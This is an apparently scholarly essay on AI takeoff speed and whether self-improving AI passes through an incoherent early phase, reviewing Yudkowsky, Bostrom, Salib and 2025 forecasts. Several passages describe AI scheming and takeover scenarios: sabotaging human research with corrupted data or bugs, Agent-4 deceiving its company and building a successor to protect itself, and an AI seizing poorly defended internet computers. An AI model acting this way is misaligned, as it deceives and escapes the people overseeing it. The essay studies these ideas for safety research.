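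Other considerations favour the classical view. A more intelligent system should be better at finding faults, and Yudkowsky expected it to be able to justify a wider range of features for itself. A system that tests every change before adopting it would also introduce fewer faults. The model treats all faults as equal, but a system that repaired its most serious faults first might be left with 50 trivial ones and behave consistently in everything that mattered. Whether *m*/*r* falls or rises as systems become more capable is an empirical question.

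### Whether a system would repair itself

The model assumes that the system tries to repair its faults, which the theorem behind Omohundro's argument does not establish. Under the theorem, an inconsistent agent is open to exploitation, but it need not want to become consistent. People buy overpriced extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same scheme, and few respond by trying to become utility maximisers. An agent that is not yet rational may not mind the small, avoidable losses that a fully rational agent would find intolerable.

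An inconsistent agent may also have a good reason to stay that way. Writing down a utility function is risky, because the agent will then sacrifice anything it left out for the smallest gain in something it included. An agent that valued ten things but understood only eight well enough to write down could permanently lose the other two. The less an agent understood itself, the more dangerous this step would look, so the objection is strongest for immature systems, which have the most inconsistencies to repair.

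The best reply is that a system needs only to want more of something and to see that a fault leaves it with less, even if it has no general wish to be rational. Much of the incentive to fix the fault then comes from scale. A person can ignore wasting $50 on a warranty twice a year, but an AI that loses one cent on each of ten million decisions a day is losing $100,000 a day, and it or its owner will probably look for the cause.

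A system's owner can want it to be consistent even if the system itself has no such goal. Omohundro's example in 2013 was Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles costing $50,000 each, so the control system has to weigh $100,000 against the damage an incoming rocket is likely to do. If it fired at a rocket heading for an empty field and ignored one heading for a school, its designers would correct it. Omohundro concluded that for important tasks, designers will be strongly motivated to build self-consistent systems.

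This reply supports part of the argument. It gives a good reason to expect that somebody will repair visible faults that waste a lot of resources, but hidden faults and those that waste little could survive. It also works better for conflicts between means than for conflicts between ends. An agent can give up a wasteful route to its goal without losing anything it values, but if two of its final goals obstruct each other, resolving the conflict would require giving up some of what it now cares about, and it might prefer to keep both goals despite the waste. Repairs by human designers also proceed at the pace of human engineering.

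Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, raised a different doubt by arguing that an AI might have good reasons to refuse to improve itself. According to the standard argument, a more capable AI with different goals would endanger humanity. Salib, a law professor, argued that an improved AI with different goals would endanger the original AI too.

Salib illustrated this with an AI that makes paper clips and is considering building a better one. If it copies its own objective into the successor, and that objective rewards only the clips that the system itself makes, the original has created a stronger rival for the same metal. Giving both a single shared objective might not help either, because AI systems can learn goals that differ from the ones their designers reward. Salib cited an AI that researchers had rewarded for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, and it learned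 to collect them all. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it could not use. In the same way, the first paper-clip AI might have come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor would then be better by the standard of the shared objective but a disaster by the standard of what the original values.

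Salib argued that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and ensuring that an improved version keeps its goals. He thought recognising the risk was the easiest and preserving its goals the hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody had solved the problem of giving a more capable AI the right goals. If an AI acquired the abilities in that order, it would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could do so safely. Salib therefore predicted a plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

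Such a plateau could preserve an AI's inconsistencies, because the AI would refuse changes that might remove them. But Salib's argument is weakest for AIs in the pre-coherent phase, because it concerns AIs that act rationally to protect their goals. An AI with conflicting goals has no single set to protect, and might accept a change one day that it would refuse the next.

Salib's argument also applies less strongly to small repairs than to new successors. Correcting a circular preference or a slow sorting method is a limited change that an AI can test and reverse, and it need not involve training a new mind. Salib allowed that an AI that only improved its hardware would run a relatively low risk. An AI's reluctance also doesn't stop people from improving it. Salib acknowledged that humans would probably go on building more capable systems, and suggested that to prevent this, AIs might have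 to sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

An AI might also compromise between refusing to improve and improving as fast as possible. *Levels of AI self improvement* suggests that an AI may prefer slow, low-level changes because they are more likely to leave its goals intact, and may turn to riskier redesigns if it is short of time or under threat. In the toy model, this caution could lower both *m* and *r*. If it cut the repair rate from 0.5 to 0.1 but the system still acquired five new faults per cycle, a phase that would have ended in four or five cycles would never end.

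## How long a hard takeoff was expected to last

How soon a self-improving AI would correct its faults depends on how long each cycle of improvement takes. The main classical writers gave no figure for how long the incoherent stage would last, but they did give figures for the whole takeoff. If the system is too weak to endanger the world when the takeoff begins and is coherent by the time it ends, the incoherent stage cannot last longer than the takeoff.

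### Forecasts and planning assumptions

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used a hard takeoff that reaches superintelligence in "weeks or hours" as a safety margin. It was one of the conservative assumptions he listed for people who design safe AI. His separate list for people who forecast the future assumed a slow takeoff, with months or years before AI surpasses human ability.

Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to explain the difference between a cautious forecast and a cautious design. Someone estimating the bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much as expected, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The engineer isn't predicting that many trucks, but a bridge that can carry them can also carry minivans. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted a design that would keep an AI friendly in the hardest conditions, so that it would also work in easier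 ones. He also argued that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of an AI that could affect billions of people deserves as much weight as a certainty of one that directs traffic for a few million.

A few pages later, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" because he thought it the most likely scenario, and not only because it was the cautious one to plan for. He gave no duration for this forecast, so quoting "weeks or hours" as his 2001 prediction combines a duration from one passage with a likelihood from another.

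In a long blog debate with Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky said that a single AI would probably pull far ahead of everything else, which he called "FOOM", and that this would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. This estimate covered only the last part of an AI's development. In *What Core Argument?* (2008), Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed how much improvement might fit into a week. Yudkowsky thought that twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^20, sounded wrong unless the AI already had nanotechnology. He suggested "some number of years" to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it developed nanotechnology, and more after that.

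On 11 December 2008 Yudkowsky loosened the time limit as well. He wrote that his core argument did not need a one-week takeoff, and that two years would still "carry the weight of the argument". Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". His case for treating two years much like one week therefore depends on secrecy as well as speed. An incoherent AI might be bad at keeping a secret, since some of its actions would undo others, but its builders could keep the secret for it.

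In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), the AI developers Bugaj and Goertzel reported a much wider range of guesses about the length of a hard takeoff, from a few milliseconds to weeks or months. The longest guess is about a billion times the shortest, so the people guessing can hardly have been reasoning from shared evidence.

Bugaj and Goertzel gave no figure of their own. They cared more about whether people could keep teaching an AI ethics as its intelligence rose. They thought this was possible during a soft takeoff, but that the teaching would have to come before a hard one, and that nobody could be sure how much time was left once the system was running without restrictions. They recommended that developers start with a version whose intelligence was capped, a stage that could last as long as the developers liked. This stage would not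 count as a pre-coherent phase if the cap kept the system below the strategic threshold.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided takeoffs into three classes by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He based these definitions on what people could do in the time available. A fast takeoff leaves almost no time to deliberate, while a slow one lets political institutions adapt. He considered a slow takeoff improbable. By his definitions, the two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky found acceptable in 2008 would be moderate.

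*Foom & Doom 1* retrospectively describes the typical scenario from this period as a jump from an "unimpressive" system to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

| Writer | Duration | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Weeks or hours | Planning assumption |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | "Ultrarapid", with no figure | Forecast |
| Vinge, 2005 | Days or so if hard, years if soft | Definition |
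| Bugaj and Goertzel, 2007 | A few milliseconds to weeks or months | Report of other people's guesses |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weeks or hours | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008 | Up to two years | Yudkowsky's allowance for his own argument |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Days or less, months or years, decades or more | Definition, with a forecast that the slowest is improbable |

The starting point of a takeoff matters as much as its duration. A system that is unimpressive when the takeoff begins presumably cannot endanger the world yet, so its whole incoherent phase has to fit into the days or months of the takeoff. Bostrom measured the takeoff from human level. Thousands of copies of a human-level system might already be dangerous, as might a system that is excellent at designing viruses but below human level in most other respects. In either case the phase could begin before the takeoff, so a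 short takeoff would not guarantee a short phase.

### A period of drift inside the takeoff

Yudkowsky's December 2008 list of positions describes something close to an incoherent phase. He expected that, by default, researchers with only shallow insight would build an AI that at first improved itself haphazardly. Its changes would make it more capable overall, but might also shift its values. Once it became smart enough to guarantee the effects of its changes, its values would stay fixed forever.

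Drifting values differ from conflicting ones. An AI whose values drift might want paper clips on Monday and staples on Tuesday, and act consistently within each day. It would still be incoherent over the week, because on Tuesday it would melt down Monday's clips to make staples.

He did not say how the time would divide between the haphazard stage and the guaranteed one. The drift would last less than a week in a one-week takeoff, but could last more than a year in a two-year takeoff. He also did not say whether the AI could threaten humanity while its values were still drifting. If it could not, there would be no pre-coherent phase, however long the drift lasted.

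Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that the AI would never make a change that might alter its values, even over a billion self-modifications in a row. A billion changes over two years is about sixteen a second. No human team could review them at that pace, so he wanted the guarantee in place beforehand.

### Machine speed

In 2001 Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a quick rise, including that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. By 2008 he had turned this into an argument about how long a takeoff would last. He measured time in serial operations, the steps a processor has to take one after another. A two-gigahertz processor takes two billion steps a second, or roughly 10^15 in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky called the range from a week to a century a narrow window, and thought a takeoff would look fast to a human "if it happens at all".

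Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff needs between 10^10 and 10^25 serial steps, and that every power of ten in that range is equally likely. A takeoff that lasts between a week and a century needs 10^15 to 10^19 steps, which covers four of the fifteen powers, so its chance is about 27%. The chance of a takeoff shorter than a week is 33%. The remaining 40% goes to those longer than a century, which are too slow to be called takeoffs. The argument therefore favours both extremes over the middle, and the case for the fast extreme needs separate support.

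It also treats the number of steps as independent of human time. Until the takeoff begins, people do most of the work on an AI, including deciding how much hardware it gets, when to train the next version and when the current version is good enough to help. These decisions take days or months for reasons unrelated to processors. If AI takes over the work a little at a time, progress starts at a human pace, speeds up, and may well spend a while inside Yudkowsky's window.

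Fast hardware does not speed up every kind of thinking equally. In a 2011 public debate, published in the same collection as his earlier exchanges with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that a new AI would do arithmetic immensely faster than a person but might at first do basic scientific research a bit more slowly. An audience member pointed out that fast thinking would not let a machine build a tank factory quickly. Yudkowsky answered that an AI need not use human factories, because it could email DNA sequences to a company that would return the proteins in seventy-two hours, then use those proteins to start building its own equipment.

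That reply also suggests a lower limit. If the AI needed ten rounds of designing, ordering and testing proteins, the rounds alone would take a month. A takeoff lasting hours would therefore have to come almost entirely from the AI changing software or moving onto existing computers.

### Spare hardware

Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which the world already has far more computing power than human-level software needs by the time programmers write it. The programmers, or the AI, could then run many copies of the software, or run it much faster, without waiting for new chips.

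During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, which could happen very quickly. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes. Yudkowsky supposed that a fairly crude design might need 10,000 times the hardware to become ten times better at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five.

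Five years is much longer than weeks or hours, so on these numbers spare hardware alone cannot produce a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky expected the rest of the speed-up to come from compounding, because each later improvement to the AI's code would also run on 10,000 times as many processors. He did not think hardware could make up for a bad design. He said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by writing down facts by hand, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

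A sudden supply of hardware might also *start* an incoherent phase, because it makes a system more powerful without changing its goals. An AI too slow to be dangerous on a thousand processors could cross the strategic threshold within minutes of reaching ten million, with its inconsistencies intact. How long the phase then lasted would depend on how quickly the enlarged system repaired them.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

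The third reason for expecting a fast takeoff was that an AI could use each gain in intelligence to look for the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that human history has mostly lacked this kind of feedback. Agriculture, science and computers each helped people invent more, but none let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in the human record.

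Yudkowsky supported this with the history of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also about natural selection working on brains, and engineers working on software could meet obstacles at quite different points.

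In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that there would be plenty to improve above the human level. He said people lose so much time to false leads, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom that fixing those flaws alone might speed up the mental part of science a thousandfold. Hanson disagreed about what follows from noticing such flaws. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

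Yudkowsky also argued that a process feeding on its own output should either peter out or explode. He thought a gentle rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely. But even an explosive process may be slow. Money in a savings account feeds on its own output and grows exponentially, yet at 2% annual interest it takes 35 years to double. Feedback determines the shape of the curve, but how fast it rises depends on other factors.

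Yudkowsky's estimate of "weeks or hours" was his judgement of how the reasons added up, made without a quantitative model. In 2008 he wrote that he did not believe anyone could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, because it would include too many jumps and bottlenecks, and that he would stick to qualitative predictions. In 2013 he wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve an AI's general problem-solving ability, and proposed that researchers write down explicit curves for the returns and test them against history.

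For contrast, the same text cites a 1998 prediction by Hanson that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in one month to one year. Four such doublings, a sixteenfold rise, would take between four months and four years. That would be spectacular growth by any historical standard, but Yudkowsky describes it as slow enough to give humans some chance to react.

### Bostrom's equation

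In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the various reasons into one equation:

d*I*/d*t* = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *t* is time. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that the builders and the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to raise the system's intelligence further. Faster machines and spare hardware can increase optimisation power, and readily available improvements keep recalcitrance low. Bostrom expected a marked change at what he called the crossover, the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

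The equation also gives the length of the pre-coherent phase. Write *O* for optimisation power and *R* for recalcitrance. A small gain d*I* then takes a time of (*R*/*O*) d*I*. Adding up those times from the strategic threshold *S* to the coherence threshold *C* gives

*T* = ∫ (*R*/*O*) d*I*, taken from *I* = *S* to *I* = *C*.

This is the earlier formula for the length of the phase, with the rate of growth written as *O*/*R*. This form assumes that *O* and *R* depend only on how intelligent the system already is. If a company doubled its research staff halfway through, *O* would rise for a reason unrelated to the system's intelligence, and the calculation would have to include that increase.

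For a worked example, let d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*. The number *k* sets the overall speed, and *p* describes how strongly the system's own intelligence feeds back into its growth. Let the strategic threshold be 1 and the coherence threshold 16, in arbitrary units, and let *k* be 0.693 a year. Growth then starts at the same rate whatever *p* is. The three cases correspond to different kinds of recalcitrance, if optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence:

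- With *p* = 0, recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, so the two cancel out. The system gains 0.693 units every year, and the phase lasts 15/0.693 = 21.6 years.
- With *p* = 1, recalcitrance is constant. Intelligence doubles every year, and four doublings take 4.0 years. (The exact expression is ln 16/0.693.)
- With *p* = 2, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the phase lasts (1 − 1/16)/0.693 = 1.35 years.

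Accelerating returns shorten the phase from two decades to sixteen months, which is a large effect but does not come near the weeks or hours of the classical forecasts. Making *k* a hundred times larger divides every duration by a hundred:

| Feedback | *k* = 0.693 a year | *k* = 69.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 21.6 years | 79 days |
| *p* = 1 | 4.0 years | 15 days |
| *p* = 2 | 1.35 years | 5 days |

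In this example, the phase lasts only days with both the higher speed and accelerating returns. With the higher speed alone, it still lasts eleven weeks. The classical forecast therefore depends heavily on the argument about machine speed, including whether fast processors lead to fast research.

In this example, the length of the phase depends much more on the strategic threshold than on the coherence threshold. With *p* = 2 and the lower speed, the climb from 1 to 2 takes about 8.7 months, more than half of the whole phase, while the climb from 8 to 16 takes 33 days. Raising the coherence threshold from 16 to any higher number adds at most another 33 days, but lowering the strategic threshold from 1 to 0.5 adds more than seventeen months, which more than doubles the phase. Someone who expects returns like these therefore has much more reason to ask how early a system becomes dangerous than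 exactly how intelligent it must be to become coherent.

With *p* = 0 the pattern is reversed. The climb from 8 to 16 takes 11.5 years, while the climb from 0.5 to 1 takes less than nine months, so the result depends almost entirely on the level at which coherence begins. The classical writers mostly expected strong feedback. Hanson and later the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned, among other things, whether growth would involve such strong feedback.

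### Estimates from 2025

Researchers now have data on AI progress to put into equations of this kind. Forethought, a research organisation, published two studies in March 2025. In the first, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research while computer hardware stayed fixed. They argued that soon after this point, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Optimisation power would jump, as it does in the spare-hardware argument.

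To estimate recalcitrance, they compared how quickly AI software improves with how quickly research effort has to grow to keep it improving. One of their sources is OpenAI's work on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power that the leading programs needed for the same results fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

The comparison shows whether *p* is above or below 1. Suppose that each time software doubles, developers can run twice as much AI research effort on the same hardware. If software needs exactly twice the effort each time to keep doubling at a steady pace, growth stays exponential and *p* is 1. If it needs less than twice the effort, the surplus speeds up growth and *p* is above 1. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably improves faster than the effort it requires. In that case, the first systems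 able to fully automate AI research might produce far more advanced ones within months.

A takeoff lasting months is much longer than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours, but it still implies a very large speed-up in research. At one doubling every 15 months, a sixteenfold gain takes five years. For the same gain to take six months, research would have to go ten times faster on average.

Eth and Davidson considered two obstacles to a fast takeoff. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments the automated researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. If a training run took three months, four generations would take a year however clever the researchers were. They answered that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could shorten them again. That makes a takeoff of months plausible, but a takeoff of days would require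 training runs that last hours, or systems that improve a great deal without retraining.

Forethought's other study, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimates how fast research effort is growing. It measures AI's contribution by the number of human researchers needed to match it. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model at a given level of ability about tenfold, so the amount of AI labour available could grow about 25-fold a year. Human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. The study argues that if these trends continued until AI matched human researchers in total effort, the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

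At 25-fold a year, effort doubles in about eleven weeks and grows sixteenfold in a little over ten months. This is growth in optimisation power, not intelligence, so at this rate the phase would last ten months only if each doubling of effort doubled capability. Rising recalcitrance could make it longer. In the study's forecast, growth also slows within a decade as training runs meet limits on electricity and chips. But the 25-fold figure excludes any extra speed from AI researchers being smarter than human ones.

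Even progress at the slower of these speeds would leave people little time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century in which events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A pre-coherent phase of several months might be long enough for an AI company to notice strange behaviour but too short for a government to pass a law about it.

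Some forecasters have put dates on each step. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company whose AI matches its best programmers in March 2027, at greater speed and lower cost, and reaches superintelligence by that December. The takeoff lasts about nine months, which makes it moderate on Bostrom's scale.

The scenario is unusual in describing how its systems' goals change. The company's model in the spring, Agent-3, has picked up some goals its developers did not intend, but it does not plot against them. By September its successor, Agent-4, is deceiving the company to pursue its own goals, even though those goals are still tangled and it does not fully understand them. In the ending where the company races ahead, Agent-4 avoids having to sort out its goals by designing Agent-5, whose top priority is making the world safe for Agent-4.

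If AI in this story can affect the fate of the world from March, the pre-coherent phase lasts about six months if coherence means only consistent scheming, or until Agent-5 arrives towards the end of the year if it means tidy goals. These dates come from judgement and modelling, so they reflect what well-informed forecasters found plausible in 2025. The story also shows that a modern scenario can include a system that is powerful and potentially dangerous even though its goals are muddled.

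Eth and Davidson's estimate of months applies only once AI can do all the work of AI research. Until then, people do part of the work, which limits how fast the research can go.

To see what this means for *k*, suppose that AI agents can do a quarter of a company's research instantly. People still have to do the other 75%, so research can go at most 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast as without the agents. If the agents' share rises to half, the speed-up is at most 2. The hundredfold increase that turns years into days in the example would require people to do no more than 1% of the work.

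The calculation leaves out the experiments agents can run that nobody would otherwise have had time for. These add to optimisation power without replacing any human effort. But agents might be much better at some research tasks than at others. The hardest steps would then probably still need people, and so slow research down, for some time after agents had taken over the easy ones.

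## Why the early phase was thought not to matter

If people go on doing the hardest parts of AI research for years, speed alone will not make the incoherent phase short. But the classical writers had another reason to think the phase did not matter, and it does not depend on how fast AI improves. They thought that a system able to decide the fate of the world would already be coherent when it gained that ability.

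Yudkowsky relied on this idea in 2001 when discussing a fault he called autonomic blindness. An AI with this fault makes thousands of tiny decisions a second and checks each one so briefly that it never notices their combined effect. It might wipe part of its memory by clearing a million small blocks, without ever deciding to wipe it. Yudkowsky personally estimated that no AI capable of harming even one person would have this problem. He thought an AI had to be intelligent to be a serious threat, and he expected developers or the AI itself to solve the problem almost automatically on the way to that intelligence. He still told designers not to count on this happening.

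He argued more broadly that an AI's ability to do real damage is "presumably linked to intelligence", so large mistakes might have stopped by the time it reaches human level. The link is weak, because even an unintelligent AI can black out a country if someone gives it control of the power grid. Even a strong link would not show that an AI stops making large mistakes before it can do real damage, since two abilities can both rise with intelligence while one arrives years before the other.

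### The "highly optimized" thesis

Yudkowsky stated the assumption most directly in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, a short page on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. A version existed by 2015, just after the classical period. He called an agent relevant if it is powerful enough to affect existential outcomes, such as whether humanity survives, and claimed that any such agent will have gone through strong and general optimisation.

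Optimisation here means any process that keeps what works better and discards the rest, such as natural selection, machine training or a programmer fixing bugs. Yudkowsky did not define "strong" or "general" on the page. One reader guessed that "general" meant optimisation along many dimensions of the agent's thinking, rather than practice at one narrow skill.

He gave two reasons. First, the practical ways of building a powerful mind tend to involve a lot of optimisation, so an agent will have been heavily optimised before it becomes powerful. Second, an agent that becomes powerful will then optimise itself. Either reason would be enough, so the thesis fails only if both fail for the same agent. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the thesis would still hold 75% of the time.

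The two reasons have different consequences for an early phase in which an agent is powerful but incoherent. If training makes the agent coherent before it becomes powerful, there is no such phase. If the agent optimises itself only after crossing the strategic threshold, it may be incoherent until it finishes. That interval is short only if the agent improves itself quickly, so someone who doubts a hard takeoff can rely only on the reason about earlier optimisation.

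Yudkowsky also described an exception. A company might get a powerful system by running a long-understood algorithm on a million times as much hardware, without anyone having refined how the system thinks. The company would also have to stop the system from modifying itself and from creating other agents to get around that restriction. Yudkowsky thought preventing self-optimisation was the harder part. It would take more corrigibility, a willingness to be corrected by people, or tighter limits on what the system could do.

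In a later online discussion, one participant found Yudkowsky's exception puzzling because known algorithms are often highly optimised already. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, is extremely efficient at finding the shortest route through a network. On a natural reading of the thesis, the participant would have given it a probability above 95%, but would also have counted the exception as an example of it. The best answer is probably that Dijkstra's algorithm is optimised only for finding routes, so the thesis depends mostly on the word "general", which is undefined.

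Today's language models fit the exception only in part. Companies put large amounts of computing power into known training methods, and they usually keep a model's internal settings fixed while people use it. But training is a powerful optimiser, since it adjusts billions of those settings to raise the model's score. It is much less clear whether that optimisation is general enough to remove conflicts between tasks.

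Another participant in the same discussion reported that Yudkowsky had given the thesis a probability of 75%. No figure appears in the surviving copies of the page, which include Yudkowsky and alexei's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, last edited in December 2015, and Yudkowsky and Bagiński's revision of November 2025. Their opening sentence begins "The probability that" but contains no number, which suggests that the original site displayed the number separately. A reader noticed the same problem with a companion page, where Yudkowsky's estimate was visible on the original site but missing from a copy. The 75% is therefore believable, though it rests on one person's report. It also leaves a one-in-four chance that a powerful agent would not be highly optimised, which is a lot for an assumption used to justify dismissing a whole stage of AI development.

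### From optimised to coherent

A highly optimised agent is not necessarily coherent, but in the companion page, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argued that incoherence shows up as visible waste, which any strong and general optimiser tends to remove. Omohundro's circular trips are one example of such waste, and Yudkowsky added a subtler one from the economist Maurice Allais.

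Most people choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million take the certain million. Among others choosing between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. Each choice sounds sensible, but no single utility function produces both. If *a* is the value of $1 million, *b* is the value of $5 million, and winning nothing is worth zero, the first choice requires *a* > 0.9*b*, while the second requires 0.09*b* > 0.1*a*, or 0.9*b* > *a*.

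Yudkowsky showed how this contradiction could lose a player money. Two ten-sided dice decide the outcome of the second pair of gambles, and a switch decides which gamble the player holds. The player pays a penny to move the switch from the 10% chance to the 9% chance. The first die then comes up nine, the only result that allows either gamble to win. The player now has a choice between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back, for a total loss of two cents.

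An optimiser can remove this habit without using any decision theory. A training process that rewards profit would favour a system that kept its two cents, and so would a programmer who checked the accounts. The agent might also notice the loss and change its own behaviour. Yudkowsky concluded that incoherent early agents could develop into coherent advanced ones as optimisation accumulates. This comes close to predicting an early incoherent stage, though he did not say how powerful an agent would be by the end of that stage.

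Yudkowsky claimed only that people will be unable to predict any large inconsistency that hurts the agent, since the agent should be able to fix anything simple enough for a human to foresee. He did not claim full coherence, because perfect consistency takes more computation than any real agent has. For example, an agent may give one probability to a difficult theorem, then a higher one to the theorem and a helpful lemma both being true, because the lemma suggests a proof. These answers are inconsistent, since two statements can never be likelier together than one of them alone.

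This standard is easier to meet than coherence as economists define it. If a system's choices on hard problems varied at random between attempts, some would conflict, but an observer could not predict which. The observer might therefore call the system coherent even though its actions kept undoing one another.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion could be empty. As with the man who pays bank fees, every behaviour fits some utility function, so even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises twitching in that pattern. Shah accepted that intelligent agents maximise expected utility in this sense, but did not think one could infer from this whether they pursue goals.

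Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory and AI safety, tried to rescue the claim by limiting what counts as an outcome. He proposed treating possible histories of the world as the same outcome if no optimisation process would ever distinguish between them. Nobody trains, breeds or builds anything to twitch in one random pattern rather than another, so both patterns belong to the same outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can prefer the robot's actual pattern. But many optimisers pursue money, so paying twice to leave a switch where it was still counts as a loss.

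Dai's definition makes the claim informative, but it also needs to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, because such an agent could do anything and still count as consistent. The definition also makes coherence relative to what optimisers care about. If nobody checks whether an AI's advice in January agrees with its advice in June, the argument gives no reason to expect the two to agree.

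Dai and Shah also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant. Shah thought Yudkowsky was inferring from an agent's intelligence alone that it maximises expected utility. Dai answered that Yudkowsky had separated "cognitively powerful" from "highly optimized", and had described how an agent might be powerful without being highly optimised. Shah admitted he was unsure what the distinction meant, but offered to bet at even odds that he had the gist right. He added that other people in AI safety seemed to believe intelligence alone was enough, even if Yudkowsky did not.

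Dai was right about Yudkowsky's written argument. It has two steps, from power to optimisation and from optimisation to the appearance of coherence, and Yudkowsky attached exceptions to both. The reader who compared copies of the companion page reported that Yudkowsky gave the second step a probability of 85%. Multiplying that by the 75% for the first gives about 64%. This figure is only a rough guide, because an agent might be coherent without heavy optimisation and because the companion page lists the failure of the first step among its caveats. But it is far below the near-certainty that a reader might infer from his other writing.

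Dai later listed ways in which a heavily optimised agent might remain incoherent:

- It might meet a situation very different from any in its training, where nothing had ever removed its inconsistencies. An agent trained on a wide enough range of situations might escape this by learning to maximise a utility function explicitly.
- Its designers might want it to use little computing power, and accept some inconsistency as the price. Cheaper hardware would weaken this motive.
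- Its designers might prefer it to stay incoherent. One proposal for handling moral disagreement would let a different moral theory, chosen at random, control each decision. The theories might then strike a deal and merge, or one might use its turn to take over for good.

Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases in general terms. He wrote on Arbital that an advanced agent could keep a particular inconsistency if the optimisation that produced it was sure to overlook that inconsistency and the agent itself tolerated it. Scoring each task separately looks like a good candidate for this kind of optimisation. An AI managing a hospital might score well on Monday for cutting costs by closing a ward, and again on Tuesday for cutting waiting times by reopening it. Yudkowsky also advised designers of safe AI not to rely entirely on the assumption that an advanced agent will be coherent.

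AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* lists competition as another source of pressure, alongside an agent's own reasons to reform and the incentives on whatever process creates the agent. A trading firm whose AI paid to flip switches back and forth would lose money to a firm whose AI did not. But all of these pressures can take a long time to have an effect. Competition also acts on systems already in use, so some incoherent ones have to be deployed before it can eliminate them.

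### Plans that could change the world

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions in writing with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and others. By then his argument depended less on waste and more on what it takes to carry out a plan that changes the world, such as designing working nanotechnology. A problem that hard contains many smaller problems. He argued that a search for ways to solve it will usually find one set of thinking habits that fit together and work on all the smaller problems before it finds a separate trick for each, so coherence would come with the ability to do the task.

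Yudkowsky also held that the coherence can be seen in the plan itself. A plan that would succeed in building a nanotechnology factory consists of steps that lead there, whatever kind of system wrote it. But coherence within one plan does not guarantee coherence between plans. The same AI could write an excellent plan for building a dam and, a day later, an equally good one for demolishing it. Yudkowsky could reply that one plan may be enough, because if an AI stays consistent long enough to seize control of the world, its inconsistency over longer periods will not help anyone.

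Ngo accepted that a system devoted strongly enough to achieving its goals would be very dangerous. But he doubted that much followed from this about the period before such systems exist, when many other features of AI would matter too. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said everyone could agree that sufficiently capable agents would be coherent, and that Ngo's question was whether the agents that matter would be, and in the ways that matter. Shah raised a similar doubt. People are very capable without pursuing their aims nearly so single-mindedly, so he did not see why an AI that lacked such single-mindedness must be too weak to change history.

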